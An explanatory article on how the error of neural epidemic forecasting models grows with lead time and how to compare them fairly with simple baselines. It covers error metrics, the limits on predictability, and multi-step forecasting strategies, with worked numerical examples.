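# Forecast error and lead time in neural epidemic models, and how to compare them fairly with simple baselines

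## What is an epidemic forecast, and how is its error measured at each lead time?

An epidemic forecast estimates, from the counts reported so far, how many people an infectious disease will infect, send to hospital or kill in the coming days or weeks. *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (Lauer, Brown and Reich, 2020) defines a forecast as a quantitative statement about something not yet observed, conditional on data already observed. Most forecasts for public health reach one to four weeks ahead, according to *Behind the Model*, an explainer from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Hospitals use them to plan staffing, supplies and the timing of elective surgery. Scenario models look months or years ahead and depend on stated assumptions about, for example, a vaccine campaign. Forecasts don't depend on such assumptions, so anyone can check them against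 what happened.

Forecasters base some epidemic models on the biology of transmission and others on statistical patterns in past counts. Neural networks are in the second group, and researchers now use them widely to forecast cases, hospital admissions and flu-like illness. Their error rises with lead time (how far ahead they forecast), as it does for every other kind of model. How fast it rises, and whether it stays below the error of a simple rule such as repeating last week's number, depends on the data, the lead time and the error measure.

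### The series and their defects

Forecasters mostly use four data series. Cases are reported infections confirmed by a test. Admissions count patients who enter hospital with a confirmed infection, and deaths count those who die of it. The fourth series, influenza-like illness (ILI), needs no laboratory test. West Virginia OEPS's *ILINet Workfolder with Instructions on Reporting in ILINet*, a form for clinics in the US surveillance network, defines ILI as a fever of at least 100°F (37.8°C) with a cough, a sore throat or both. The weekly series gives the share of outpatient visits that meet this definition, so it also includes visits caused by other viruses with the same symptoms.

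CDC has run a flu forecasting challenge, FluSight, since the 2013–14 season. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (2026) reports that the target was influenza-like illness (ILI) up to 2019–20 and hospital admissions from 2021–22. Raw errors from the two periods are therefore in different units. For COVID-19, CDC prefers admissions to deaths as a forecast target because hospitals report admissions widely, deaths are often too rare to forecast well, and a hospital can act on a warning of a surge.

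All four series are noisy, and smaller counts are noisier relative to their size. If admissions behave like independent random events, chance alone will typically move a county's weekly count by 3, or a third, from an average of 9. A state with an average of 900 will typically vary by about 30, or 3%. Daily counts also vary with the day of the week because laboratories and offices do less at weekends and catch up afterwards, so a Monday figure may reflect the working week more than the virus. Weekly totals remove most of this variation. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a public project that collected forecasts from many teams in a common format before the outcome was known, used weeks that run from Sunday to Saturday (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022, *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*).

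Flu in temperate countries comes in winter, but the week and height of the peak vary from year to year. In the 2025–26 US season, flu hospital admissions began to climb in mid-November and peaked at more than 40,000 in the week ending December 27, according to CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026). COVID-19 has been less seasonal, and new variants, fading immunity and changes in behaviour can set off waves at other times of year. A neural network trained on only a few seasons has few examples of peaks to learn from, even if it has many weeks of data.

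The newest figures are also the least reliable. CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2026) labels all its data preliminary, and reports of flu deaths in children can reach the agency weeks after the deaths occur. The Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University, which forecasts for these hubs, described some revisions as "massive" in its *season summary 2025 presentation*, naming Arizona, Minnesota, Missouri, Hawaii and Washington, DC. Some data never arrive. US hospitals did not have to report flu admissions between late April and the end of October 2024, and CDC omits that period from its charts. These problems affect simple rules as well as neural networks, since both start from the latest value.

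### Origin, lead time and horizon

The forecast origin is the date on which someone makes a forecast. The forecast may use only data available by that date. The lead time, h, is the time from the origin to the date being predicted. The horizon, H, is the longest lead time the forecast covers.

CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) gives an example forecast with its origin on Wednesday, November 11, 2026. The last complete week in the data ended on November 7, so the weeks ending November 14, November 21, November 28 and December 5 have lead times 1, 2, 3 and 4. CDC published forecasts for the first three, so its horizon was three weeks. For the third week, its ensemble, which combines many models' forecasts, gave a range of 8,300 to 34,400 admissions. At the origin, fewer than 80% of hospitals had sent complete data for the latest week.

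Hospitals went on to report 11,734 admissions for the week ending November 14, according to CDC data cited in *Map shows where flu cases are surging ahead of Thanksgiving* (Gibbs, 2026). The count for the week ending November 28 was 17,955, up 75% in three weeks, according to *Influenza* (Endemicity, 2026), a website that republishes the official series. That growth implies about 10,260 admissions in the last week before the origin. The last-value baseline repeats the latest observation for every future week, so its forecasts would have been too low by roughly 1,500 admissions at lead 1 and 7,700 at lead 3.

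Projects number weeks differently. Under the COVID-19 hub's rule, as Cramer and colleagues describe it, a "1 week ahead" forecast submitted on a Wednesday is for the following week, so the week ending November 14 would have had lead time 0. Another hub's submission guide, *Targets and horizons*, extends the numbering to zero and below for weeks that are over but whose counts are still incomplete. Forecasters call an estimate for such a week a nowcast. The "one-week-ahead" errors reported in two papers may therefore come from tasks of different difficulty.

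### How a network turns past values into a forecast

A neural forecaster computes one or more future values from a window of recent values, such as the last 12 weeks of admissions. The calculation uses thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm runs the network on many past windows, compares each output with the values that followed, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

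A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is the most common recurrent model. It processes the window one week at a time and carries a list of numbers, the memory state c, from each week to the next. At week t it uses the new value and its own previous output to compute three sets of multipliers between 0 and 1, called gates. The forget gate f scales down the old memory, the input gate i controls how much of a candidate update g enters, and the output gate controls how much of the memory passes on to the next calculation. The memory update is c<sub>t</sub> = f<sub>t</sub>c<sub>t−1</sub> + i<sub>t</sub>g<sub>t</sub>, element by element. The memory can retain some information from the first week until the end of the window if f stays near 1, but loses most of what it held whenever f falls near 0. After the last week, an output layer (in the simplest case a weighted sum) converts the final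 state into the forecast. An LSTM uses the same weights every week, so it can process a window of any length.

A transformer, the standard attention-based model, processes all the weeks in the window together. It first turns each week, or each short block of weeks, into a list of numbers that encodes both the value and its position in the window. From each list it computes three more: a query, a key and a value. The weight of week j in the updated description of week i is proportional to exp(q<sub>i</sub>·k<sub>j</sub>/√d), where d is the length of the query and key lists, so week j contributes more when its key matches week i's query more closely. The weights for each week i sum to 1, and its updated description is the weighted average of all the value lists. After several such layers, an output layer produces the forecast. Week 1 can influence the forecast directly, without passing through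 eleven memory updates. The position has to be encoded with the data because the attention step doesn't mark one week as earlier than another.

Either kind of network can express uncertainty if its output layer produces several quantiles instead of a single number. A quantile is a value that the outcome should fall below with a stated probability.

### The measures

Suppose a tester makes forecasts from N origins. Write y<sub>t+h</sub> for the value observed h weeks after origin t, and ŷ<sub>t+h|t</sub> for the forecast of it. The root-mean-squared error and the mean absolute error at lead h are

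$$\mathrm{RMSE}(h)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\left(y_{t+h}-\hat y_{t+h|t}\right)^2},\qquad \mathrm{MAE}(h)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\left|y_{t+h}-\hat y_{t+h|t}\right|.$$

Root mean squared error (RMSE) and mean absolute error (MAE) are both in the units of the data, and lower is better. Squared error is lowest on average when the forecast is the mean of the possible outcomes, while absolute error is lowest when it is their median. *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (Held and Meyer, 2018) describes a simulation in which a naive rule beat the mean forecasts of the model that had generated the data, because the scoring used absolute error. A network trained on squared error and then ranked by MAE is at a similar disadvantage.

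An RMSE of 500 admissions means little without knowing how hard the task was. Dividing by the error of a baseline on the same forecasts supplies that context:

$$\mathrm{relative\ RMSE}(h)=\frac{\mathrm{RMSE}_{\text{model}}(h)}{\mathrm{RMSE}_{\text{baseline}}(h)},\qquad \mathrm{skill}(h)=1-\mathrm{relative\ RMSE}(h).$$

A relative RMSE of 0.8 corresponds to a skill of 0.2, or 20% less error than the baseline. Negative skill means the baseline did better. Readers can interpret skill only if they know the baseline, which may be the last observed value, the same week in earlier years or something more elaborate.

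Forecasts with prediction intervals need another measure. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, Lauer and colleagues recommend the interval score, which adds a penalty for any miss to the width of the interval:

$$\mathrm{IS}_\alpha=(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\,l-y)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\,y-u).$$

The weighted interval score (WIS) combines K such intervals with the median forecast m:

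$$\mathrm{WIS}=\frac{1}{K+\frac12}\left(\frac12\,|y-m|+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\mathrm{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right).$$

If a forecast has a median of 100 and a single 80% interval from 80 to 140, and the outcome is 160, the interval is 60 wide and misses by 20. With α = 0.2, its interval score is 60 + 10 × 20 = 260. The WIS is then (0.5 × 60 + 0.1 × 260)/1.5, or about 37. The absolute error of the median alone is 60, so stating some uncertainty improved the forecaster's score. If every interval shrinks to a single point, the WIS equals the absolute error. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) splits the WIS into parts for interval width, over-prediction and under-prediction, which helps to distinguish a vague forecast from a wrong one. CDC's COVID-19 hub asks for at least 23 quantiles, enough for a median and 11 intervals. In FluSight, CDC divides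 each model's WIS by that of a last-value baseline, and a ratio below 1 again means the model did better than the baseline.

### Ten forecasts by hand

A hospital group might record weekly flu admissions of 100, 120, 150, 180, 300, 240 and 200 over seven weeks. At the end of each week from 1 to 5, a model and the last-value baseline both forecast admissions one and two weeks ahead. Repeating a test from successive origins is called rolling-origin evaluation. Each error is the observed number of admissions minus the forecast.

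| Origin (week) | Last value | Observed, h = 1 | Model (error) | Baseline error | Observed, h = 2 | Model (error) | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 120 | 110 (10) | 20 | 150 | 130 (20) | 50 |
| 2 | 120 | 150 | 140 (10) | 30 | 180 | 170 (10) | 60 |
| 3 | 150 | 180 | 170 (10) | 30 | 300 | 90 (210) | 150 |
| 4 | 180 | 300 | 250 (50) | 120 | 240 | 230 (10) | 60 |
| 5 | 300 | 240 | 260 (−20) | −60 | 200 | 190 (10) | −100 |

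At lead 1 the model's squared errors are 100, 100, 100, 2,500 and 400. Their mean is 640, and the square root of that is 25.3. The same calculation gives the other entries.

| Lead | RMSE, model | RMSE, baseline | Relative RMSE | Skill | MAE, model | MAE, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 1 | 25.3 | 63.6 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 20 | 52 |
| h = 2 | 94.7 | 91.9 | 1.03 | −0.03 | 52 | 84 |
| Both, pooled | 69.3 | 79.0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 36 | 68 |

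The model cut the error by 60% one week ahead but was slightly worse than the baseline two weeks ahead. A paper that printed only the pooled row would report a 12% improvement over the baseline, which would mislead someone who needs two weeks to arrange extra staff. The single figure also depends on the method of averaging. Pooling gives a relative RMSE of 0.88, while the mean of the two relative RMSEs is 0.71.

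The model's RMSE at lead 2 is higher than the baseline's because of one forecast. From week 3, the model predicted 90 admissions for the peak week, which had 300. That error accounts for 44,100 of the model's total squared error of 44,800 at this lead, or 98%. Excluding the forecasts made from week 3 lowers the relative RMSE from 1.03 to 0.19. Even with the missed peak included, the model's MAE at lead 2 is 52, compared with 84 for the baseline.

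Real peaks affect squared error in the same way. CDC reports that even the 95% intervals of the FluSight ensemble did not capture the rise in admissions in late December 2025. In squared error, one miss of 20,000 admissions counts as much as a hundred misses of 2,000. Lauer and colleagues point out that counts near a peak are both larger and more variable, and suggest using logarithms or relative measures to even out the scale. But taking logarithms worsens the relative RMSE of the model in the table to 1.18 at lead 2, because 90 is proportionally so far below 300. It is also not obvious that a tester should give such a miss less weight, since hospitals most need warning of the peak week. Reporting both RMSE and MAE at each lead at least makes the influence of a single week visible.

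In a test on Swiss flu data, a model beat a seasonal baseline one week ahead but did worse than the baseline over 30-week forecasts. Held and Meyer tested several statistical models on weekly ILI counts, first with 213 one-week-ahead forecasts and then with 30-week forecasts from the start of December in each of four seasons. The best model one week ahead, a regression for counts with a yearly cycle, had an RMSE of 1,769, against 5,010 for a seasonal baseline built from the same calendar week in earlier years. Over the 30-week forecasts, the model's RMSE was 8,749 and the baseline's was 6,527. The relative RMSE therefore rose from 0.35 to 1.34. Because the second figure pools all 30 leads, it does not show in which week the baseline became more accurate than the model.

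## Why would error grow with lead time even for a perfect model?

Some of the error in the Swiss flu forecasts would have remained even if the model had been perfect. A perfect model knows how likely each outcome is, given the data available at the origin, but it can't know who will infect whom next week. Write m for the mean of the possible outcomes at lead h, given those data. The expected squared error of any forecast ŷ then has two parts:

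$$E\left[(y_{t+h}-\hat y)^2\right]=E\left[(y_{t+h}-m)^2\right]+E\left[(\hat y-m)^2\right].$$

Forecast error has two parts. The first is the spread of outcomes around their mean, which no model can remove. The second is the error the model adds by missing that mean, for instance when a network feeds its own predictions back as input. A larger network or longer training can reduce only the second part. *On the Limits of Prediction* (Catt, 2026) proves a similar split for forecasts stated as probabilities. The first part depends on the forecaster's data, so a new source such as virus levels in wastewater can lower it.

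### Two series with known rules

In a random walk, each week's value is last week's value plus an independent random shock with mean zero and variance σ². After h weeks, the series has moved by the sum of h shocks. Because future shocks average zero, the best forecast is the last observed value, and its error has variance hσ². The lowest possible RMSE is therefore σ√h, which doubles between week 1 and week 4 and has no upper limit.

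A first-order autoregression adds a pull towards a long-run average. Let x be the distance from that average, with x<sub>t+1</sub> = 0.9x<sub>t</sub> + e<sub>t+1</sub>, where the shocks e have variance 1. Substituting the rule into itself h times gives

$$x_{t+h}=0.9^h x_t+e_{t+h}+0.9\,e_{t+h-1}+\dots+0.9^{h-1}e_{t+1}.$$

The best forecast is 0.9<sup>h</sup>x<sub>t</sub>, and the shocks make up its error. University notes titled *Forecasting the AR(1) Time Series Model* derive the variance of that error, and its square root is the lowest possible RMSE:

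$$\mathrm{RMSE}(h)=\sqrt{1+0.81+\dots+0.81^{h-1}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-0.81^h}{0.19}}.$$

Each shock shrinks by a tenth every week, so early shocks add less to the error than recent ones. The RMSE rises towards a limit of √(1/0.19), or 2.29, which is the standard deviation of the series. It reaches 94% of that limit by week 10. By then the forecast is close to the long-run average, and predicting further ahead adds little error.

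| Lead | Random walk, best RMSE (σ = 1) | Autoregression, best RMSE | Autoregression, last-value RMSE | Autoregression, best relative RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.35 | 1.41 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 1.57 | 1.69 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.73 | 1.90 | 0.91 |
| Very long | No limit | 2.29 | 3.24 | 0.71 |

No model can beat the last-value baseline on a random walk. On this autoregression, a perfect model beats the baseline by only 3% one week ahead and 9% four weeks ahead, so its skill rises with lead time even though its error also rises. A small gain reported at one week may therefore be close to the largest gain possible.

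Some forecasters multiply the one-week error by √h to get the error at week h, whatever the series. *An inappropriate prediction interval* (1990) points out that this is correct only for a random walk. For the autoregression above, it gives an error of 3.16 at week 10, but the true error is 2.15.

### Exponential growth

Shocks add up in both of those series, but in a growing epidemic they multiply because each extra case infects others. Suppose there are 1,000 cases this week and the true growth rate is 0.20 a week, so there will be 1,000e<sup>0.20h</sup> cases after h weeks. A forecaster estimates the rate as 0.30. The errors below come from unrounded figures.

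| Week | Actual cases | Forecast | Forecast error | Last-value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,221 | 1,350 | 128 | 221 |
| 2 | 1,492 | 1,822 | 330 | 492 |
| 3 | 1,822 | 2,460 | 637 | 822 |
| 4 | 2,226 | 3,320 | 1,095 | 1,226 |
| 5 | 2,718 | 4,482 | 1,763 | 1,718 |

The error grows more than eightfold from week 1 to week 4, and by week 5 the forecast is worse than repeating the last value. If the same forecast is scored on the logarithm of the counts, its error rises in a straight line, from 0.1 in week 1 to 0.4 in week 4. A study that scores logarithms will therefore show a much gentler rise than one that scores raw counts.

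Even a perfect model could make the mistake of 0.10 when case counts are small. If the forecaster estimates growth from two weekly counts of 819 and 1,000, chance variation gives the estimate a standard error of about 0.05. For a small county with counts of 82 and 100, the standard error is 0.15, so a mistake of 0.10 is ordinary. A longer history helps only if the growth rate has stayed the same. If the rate drifts by random weekly steps with a standard deviation of 0.05, even someone who knows today's rate exactly will have a typical error in log cases of 0.05 at week 1 and 0.27 at week 4, because an early change in the rate affects every later week.

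Chance matters even when the rate is fixed and known. In *Intrinsic Randomness in Epidemic Modelling Beyond Statistical Uncertainty*, Penn, Laydon and colleagues (2022) modelled an epidemic whose parameters they knew exactly and still found a wide range of outcomes. The second wave had fewer expected infections than the first but a larger variance, because uncertainty from the first wave carried over. When they forecast the 2003 SARS outbreak in Hong Kong from day 60, uncertainty was 1.3 times as large with chance included as with uncertainty about transmission alone. They also found that, from its start, the outbreak could have grown to more than six times its actual size at the pessimistic end of their transmission estimates.

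The difference between those two figures depends partly on how many people are already infected. Suppose each case leads to a random number of cases the following week, drawn from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.22. The standard deviation at week 4 is then about 5% of the mean if there are 1,000 cases at the start, and about 50% if there are 10. An uncertain growth rate is probably the bigger problem for a large state in flu season, while chance may matter as much or more in a new outbreak. *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* finds that outbreaks that are already dying out are also hard to predict. Even with exact parameters, the standard deviation of the final size exceeds its mean unless people stop being infectious at least about 2.41 times as fast as they infect others.

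### Turning points, behaviour and new variants

A turning point is harder to forecast than steady growth because the growth rate changes sign, and past counts may give little warning of when it will. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted a model of infection and lockdown to Spain's daily COVID-19 cases up to March 29, 2020. In the model, lockdown ends the growth only if it is strict enough to pass a threshold. Below the threshold, growth slows for a time and then continues exponentially at a lower rate. Growth slows in both cases, so forecasters can't tell from a slowdown whether it will end.

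The fit gave a 26% chance that the lockdown would produce a peak. Its 95% range ran from a flattening curve to continued exponential growth. Cases did peak around April 18, but Spain had tightened the lockdown on March 30, so the peak doesn't test the 26% estimate. Castro and colleagues then repeated the exercise with error-free data simulated from their own model, and the forecasts still spread out over time. Their fitting method continued to allow for noise of unknown size, which probably explains some of that spread. But the exercise shows that many different futures can match the same rising curve.

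People also react to an epidemic, and sometimes to the forecast itself. *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* notes that exponential growth models that leave out interventions and changes in behaviour can greatly overestimate an epidemic. It also suggests that the dire early estimates probably helped prompt the strong international response. A forecast can therefore turn out wrong because people acted on it.

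Total cases can fall while a new variant spreads. Suppose 980 of this week's 1,000 cases come from an old variant that is shrinking at a rate of 0.1 a week, and 20 come from a new one growing at 0.7. Total cases were 1,093 last week and will be 927 next week, 883 the week after, 986 in week 4 and 1,872 in week 6. A forecaster who extends last week's percentage decline predicts 701 for week 4 and 587 for week 6. Any model that uses only the totals is unlikely to predict the rise, but genetic sequencing of samples could reveal it.

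### Why error can level off or fall

The autoregression's forecast error has a ceiling because the process always returns towards its average. Flu also returns towards an average each year, but that average depends on the calendar week. Error may therefore rise for some weeks and then fall when the target date is in the quiet season. For example, a forecast made in January may have a smaller error for July than for February. Catt points out that information about the future can be concentrated at seasonal lead times, with little at the leads in between.

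Within one outbreak, error also falls as infections die out. Rojas-Venegas, Gallarta-Sáenz and colleagues (2024), in *Quantum-Like Approaches Unveil the Intrinsic Limits of Predictability in Compartmental Models*, calculated the probability of every possible number of infections over time in a population of 100, with fixed transmission and recovery rates. Uncertainty was greatest around the peak and vanished late in the outbreak. Chance has a larger effect in such a small population, but error would also fall late in an outbreak in a large one, because when very few people are infected, even a forecast that is off by half is off by only a few cases.

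After an epidemic peaks, its final size is easier to forecast than its end date. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* found that estimates of the final size of Brazil's Zika outbreaks settled once the data ran slightly past the turning point. But three weeks after Spain's peak, Castro and colleagues' model still gave a range of about three months for when cases would fall below 1,000.

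### Are some epidemics inherently harder to forecast?

If part of the error is unavoidable, it should be possible to measure how predictable a series is without choosing a model. Scarpino and Petri (2019), in *On the predictability of infectious disease outbreaks*, used permutation entropy, which measures how evenly a series uses the possible patterns of rise and fall. For patterns of d successive values there are d! possible orderings. If ordering π makes up a share p<sub>π</sub> of the patterns, predictability is

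$$\chi=1-\frac{-\sum_\pi p_\pi\log p_\pi}{\log(d!)}.$$

In white noise, all the orderings are equally common, so χ is near 0. The seven weekly admissions used earlier (100, 120, 150, 180, 300, 240 and 200) contain five runs of three weeks. Three runs rise throughout, one rises and then partly falls back, and one falls throughout. These orderings have shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which give a χ of 0.47.

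Scarpino and Petri applied the measure to more than 25 years of weekly US state data on nine diseases, including flu, measles, polio and whooping cough. They took windows of up to about 100 weeks from each series, starting at 1,000 random points. Most single outbreaks were predictable by this measure, but for all nine diseases predictability fell as the window grew. Measles became less predictable after vaccination began. They conclude that the rules generating the data change over time, so a long record mixes several kinds of behaviour. This could be a problem for networks trained on decades of data, although the study doesn't show that the extra data would make the forecasts worse.

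The study describes an "entropy barrier" to forecasting, but it plots this barrier against the length of the record, so it does not give a maximum lead time. Scarpino and Petri also did not compare entropy with the errors of actual forecasts, and evidence from other studies on that link is mixed. In a 2020 challenge to forecast West Nile virus, average skill was higher in counties with lower permutation entropy. On electricity data, *Beyond Model Ranking* (2025) found correlations of only 0.01 to 0.12 between permutation entropy and one model's errors. One likely reason for the weak correlations is that permutation entropy does not reflect the scale of the data. Doubling every value in a series leaves its entropy unchanged but quadruples the squared error of a forecast that is off by the same percentage.

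White and León (2026), in *Forecastability of infectious disease time series*, made the comparison with real forecasts. They used spectral entropy, which measures how evenly the variation in a series is spread over fast and slow cycles. If f(ω) is the share of variation at frequency ω, forecastability is

$$\Omega=1-\frac{-\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} f(\omega)\log f(\omega)\,d\omega}{\log(2\pi)}.$$

The measure is 0% for white noise and close to 100% for a single smooth wave. White and León calculated it for COVID-19 and flu admissions in each US state and the country as a whole, over the 2022–23 and 2023–24 seasons. They compared it with the scores of the forecast hubs' ensembles and last-value baselines, after taking logarithms so that large states did not dominate.

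For COVID-19 in 2022–23, forecastability ranged from 10% in Idaho to 30% for the whole country. Over that range, the ensemble's WIS on the log scale fell from 0.26 to 0.14. In all four combinations of disease and season, the ensemble beat the baseline by more where forecastability was higher. For each additional 10 percentage points of forecastability, the ratio of ensemble to baseline WIS was 0.05 to 0.12 lower. The pattern held at every lead time tested, up to four weeks.

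White and León's regression table only partly supports their statement that the baseline's performance hardly varied with forecastability. As forecastability rose, the baseline's MAE also fell significantly in three of the four combinations, and for COVID-19 in 2022–23 it fell slightly faster than the ensemble's. The baseline's WIS fell significantly in one combination and rose in another. Series with high forecastability are therefore often easier for the baseline too, and much of the ensemble's extra advantage on them seems to come from better prediction intervals.

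Forecastability scores may also reflect noise in the counts more than anything about the disease. They rose with population, and smoothing the data raised them further. When White and León replaced rolling seven-day sums with true weekly data, the link with population remained significant in only one of the four combinations. Scores did vary between seasons in the same place, with California's flu admissions scoring 41.6% in 2017–18 and 19.5% in 2021–22. This variation could help explain why a model does well one year and badly the next, but White and León calculated each score from the complete season, which isn't available when a forecast is made.

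## How do neural models forecast several steps ahead, and what does each method add to the error?

How much error a network adds to the unavoidable part depends on how well it fits past data and on how it produces forecasts for weeks 1 to 4. It can forecast one week at a time, reusing its own forecasts as inputs, or forecast every week directly from observed data.

### From one week to four

Suppose a network takes the last 12 weeks of admissions as input and the horizon is four weeks. For an iterated forecast, the network learns only to predict the next week. The forecaster then adds the week 1 forecast to the window as if it were an observation, drops the oldest week, and runs the same network again to get week 2. If m is the trained network,

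$$\hat y_{t+1}=m(y_t,\dots,y_{t-11}),\qquad \hat y_{t+2}=m(\hat y_{t+1},y_t,\dots,y_{t-10}).$$

By week 4, three of the 12 inputs are forecasts. In *A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting*, Ben Taieb, Bontempi and colleagues (2011) warn that accuracy may suffer most when the lead time exceeds the window length, because every input is then a forecast.

The forecaster can instead train four direct models, one for each lead time. Model m<sub>h</sub> learns from 12-week windows, each paired with the value h weeks after it, so all its inputs are observed. A multi-output network also uses only observed inputs, but its output layer produces four forecasts, one for each week, and training reduces their average error. The four forecasts share all the weights before the output layer. Some forecasters compromise and train one multi-output network for weeks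 1 and 2 and another for weeks 3 and 4.

| Model | Method | How it produces the later weeks |
|---|---|---|
| One-step LSTM | Iterated | Takes its own last forecast as the next input |
| DeepAR (recurrent) | Iterated, by simulation | Draws a random value from its forecast distribution, takes that as the next input, and repeats this for many paths |
| Chronos, original version (attention-based) | Iterated, by simulation | Works like DeepAR, but with values rounded to a fixed list of levels |
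| Encoder-decoder LSTM | Either | Depends on the decoder |
| PatchTST, iTransformer (attention-based) | Multi-output | A final layer converts the processed window into all the forecasts together |
| EpiFNP (built for epidemics) | Separate direct models | Uses a different model for each lead |

In an encoder-decoder LSTM, one LSTM condenses the window into a memory state, and a second, the decoder, uses it to produce the forecasts. The forecast is iterated if the decoder takes its own previous forecast as input, and direct if it uses only the memory state and the week number. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, makes the same point about decoders in general. Readers therefore can't tell which method a paper used if it only describes its model as "an LSTM".

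Chronos is a foundation model pretrained on many unrelated series. *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (Jafari, Fox and colleagues, 2026) explains that Chronos treats a series like a sentence, with each rounded value as a word. The original version generates future values one at a time. A later version, Chronos-Bolt, produces a block of future values together, so a model's name doesn't always identify its forecasting method.

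### How an error passes from one week to the next

For simplicity, suppose the network uses only the latest value. Write e<sub>h</sub> for the error of the iterated forecast at lead h, and u<sub>h+1</sub> for the error the network would make one week ahead if it started from the value actually observed at lead h. Then

$$e_{h+1}=m(y_{t+h})-m(\hat y_{t+h|t})+u_{h+1}\approx s\,e_h+u_{h+1}.$$

Here s is the local slope of the network, the change in its output per unit change in its input. Each week's error is the previous week's error times s, plus that week's one-step error. A slope of 0.9 shrinks an earlier error by a tenth each week, a slope of 1 leaves it unchanged, and a slope above 1 makes it grow. In an epidemic that grows at a rate of 0.20 a week, the slope is e<sup>0.20</sup>, or 1.22, so an error of 100 cases in week 1 adds 182 cases to the error in week 4. If the network uses a 12-week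 window, it has a slope for each input, and a matrix replaces s.

The fresh error u contains the week's random shock and any mistake in the fit. For example, suppose the earlier autoregression, whose true coefficient is 0.9, is fitted with a coefficient of 0.95. The iterated forecast for week h then multiplies today's distance from the average by 0.95<sup>h</sup> instead of the correct 0.9<sup>h</sup>.

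| Lead | Correct multiplier | Iterated multiplier | Difference | Best possible RMSE | RMSE of iterated forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.950 | 0.050 | 1.000 | 1.007 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.903 | 0.093 | 1.345 | 1.362 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.857 | 0.128 | 1.570 | 1.598 |
| 4 | 0.656 | 0.815 | 0.158 | 1.731 | 1.769 |

The coefficient error more than triples, from 0.05 at week 1 to 0.16 at week 4, and peaks at 0.26 around week 13 before shrinking as both multipliers approach zero. But it raises the RMSE by only 0.7% at week 1 and 2.2% at week 4, because the shocks cause most of the error. Compounding adds much more error when the slope is above 1, as in the earlier example of exponential growth, which was in effect an iterated forecast with a slope of 1.35 instead of 1.22.

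Iteration can add error even if the one-step model is perfect. Ben Taieb and Atiya (2016), in *A Bias and Variance Analysis for Multi-Step-Ahead Time Series Forecasting*, show that this happens when the relation between one week and the next is curved. Suppose x admissions this week lead, on average, to 1.5x − x²/2,000 next week. Starting from 1,000, the best forecast for next week is 1,000, and an iterated forecast for the week after is also 1,000. But if next week's count is equally likely to be 800 or 1,200, the week after will average 880 or 1,080, so the correct forecast is 980. DeepAR and the original Chronos largely avoid this bias because they feed back random draws, such as 800 and 1,200, and average only at the end.

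### Training on observed inputs, forecasting from predicted ones

A one-step network is trained only on observed values. To forecast beyond week 1, it takes its own earlier forecasts as inputs. These forecasts are smoother than real counts and contain errors unlike any in the training data.

This mismatch increases error when the reported counts are noisy. Suppose the same autoregression describes true admissions, and independent reporting noise makes up a fifth of the variance of the reported counts. Only 80% of a typical deviation from the average is then real, so the best one-week forecast from the latest report multiplies that deviation by 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. That forecast contains no reporting noise, but an iterated model still discounts it for noise by another fifth at each step. By week 4 its multiplier is 0.72<sup>4</sup>, or 0.27, while the best multiplier is 0.9<sup>4</sup> × 0.8,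 or 0.52. This raises the RMSE at week 4 by about 4%, twice the effect of the wrong coefficient in the table. A longer window reduces the problem because the network can average several reports and separate the noise from the trend.

Scheduled sampling is one remedy. During training, it replaces randomly chosen observed inputs with the network's own forecasts, rarely at first and then more often, so that the network gradually adapts to the inputs it will receive when forecasting. The forecaster has to choose how quickly to increase the share of replaced inputs, and a network trained too early on its own poor forecasts may learn little.

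A more thorough remedy is to run the network through the whole horizon during training and reduce the error at every lead. Ben Taieb and Atiya also tested a version that iterates the model but fits separate weights for each lead. They simulated it with a nearest-neighbour method, which forecasts from the most similar past windows. This version did about as well as ordinary one-step training at short leads and better at long ones, mainly because its forecasts varied less from one training sample to another.

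Training on later weeks can make the first week's forecast less accurate. In the example with reporting noise, the best coefficient for week 1 is 0.72, but an iterated model with a one-week window needs a coefficient of 0.85 to get week 4 right, because week 4 requires 0.52, which is 0.85<sup>4</sup>.

### What direct forecasts give up

Direct forecasts avoid this feedback, but the forecaster still has to estimate the relation between today and a later week from limited data. With 100 weeks from the noise-free autoregression, the standard large-sample formula gives the one-week coefficient a standard error of about 0.04, so a fitted value of 0.95 would not be unusual. The week-4 multiplier has a standard error of about 0.13 if the forecaster iterates the one-week model and 0.14 if they fit it directly. The direct estimate is less precise because four-week errors from neighbouring origins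 share most of their shocks, so 100 of them contain less information than 100 one-week errors. A direct model for lead h also has h − 1 fewer training pairs than the one-week model.

Separate models can produce inconsistent paths too. Ben Taieb and colleagues describe a case in which the best forecast is a smooth trend but the direct models give a "broken curve" because they forecast each week independently. A hospital might then see a dip in week 3 that comes only from a difference between two fitted networks. Separate distributions for each week also don't give the probability that admissions will stay above capacity for three weeks running, but simulated paths from a model such as DeepAR can be used to estimate it.

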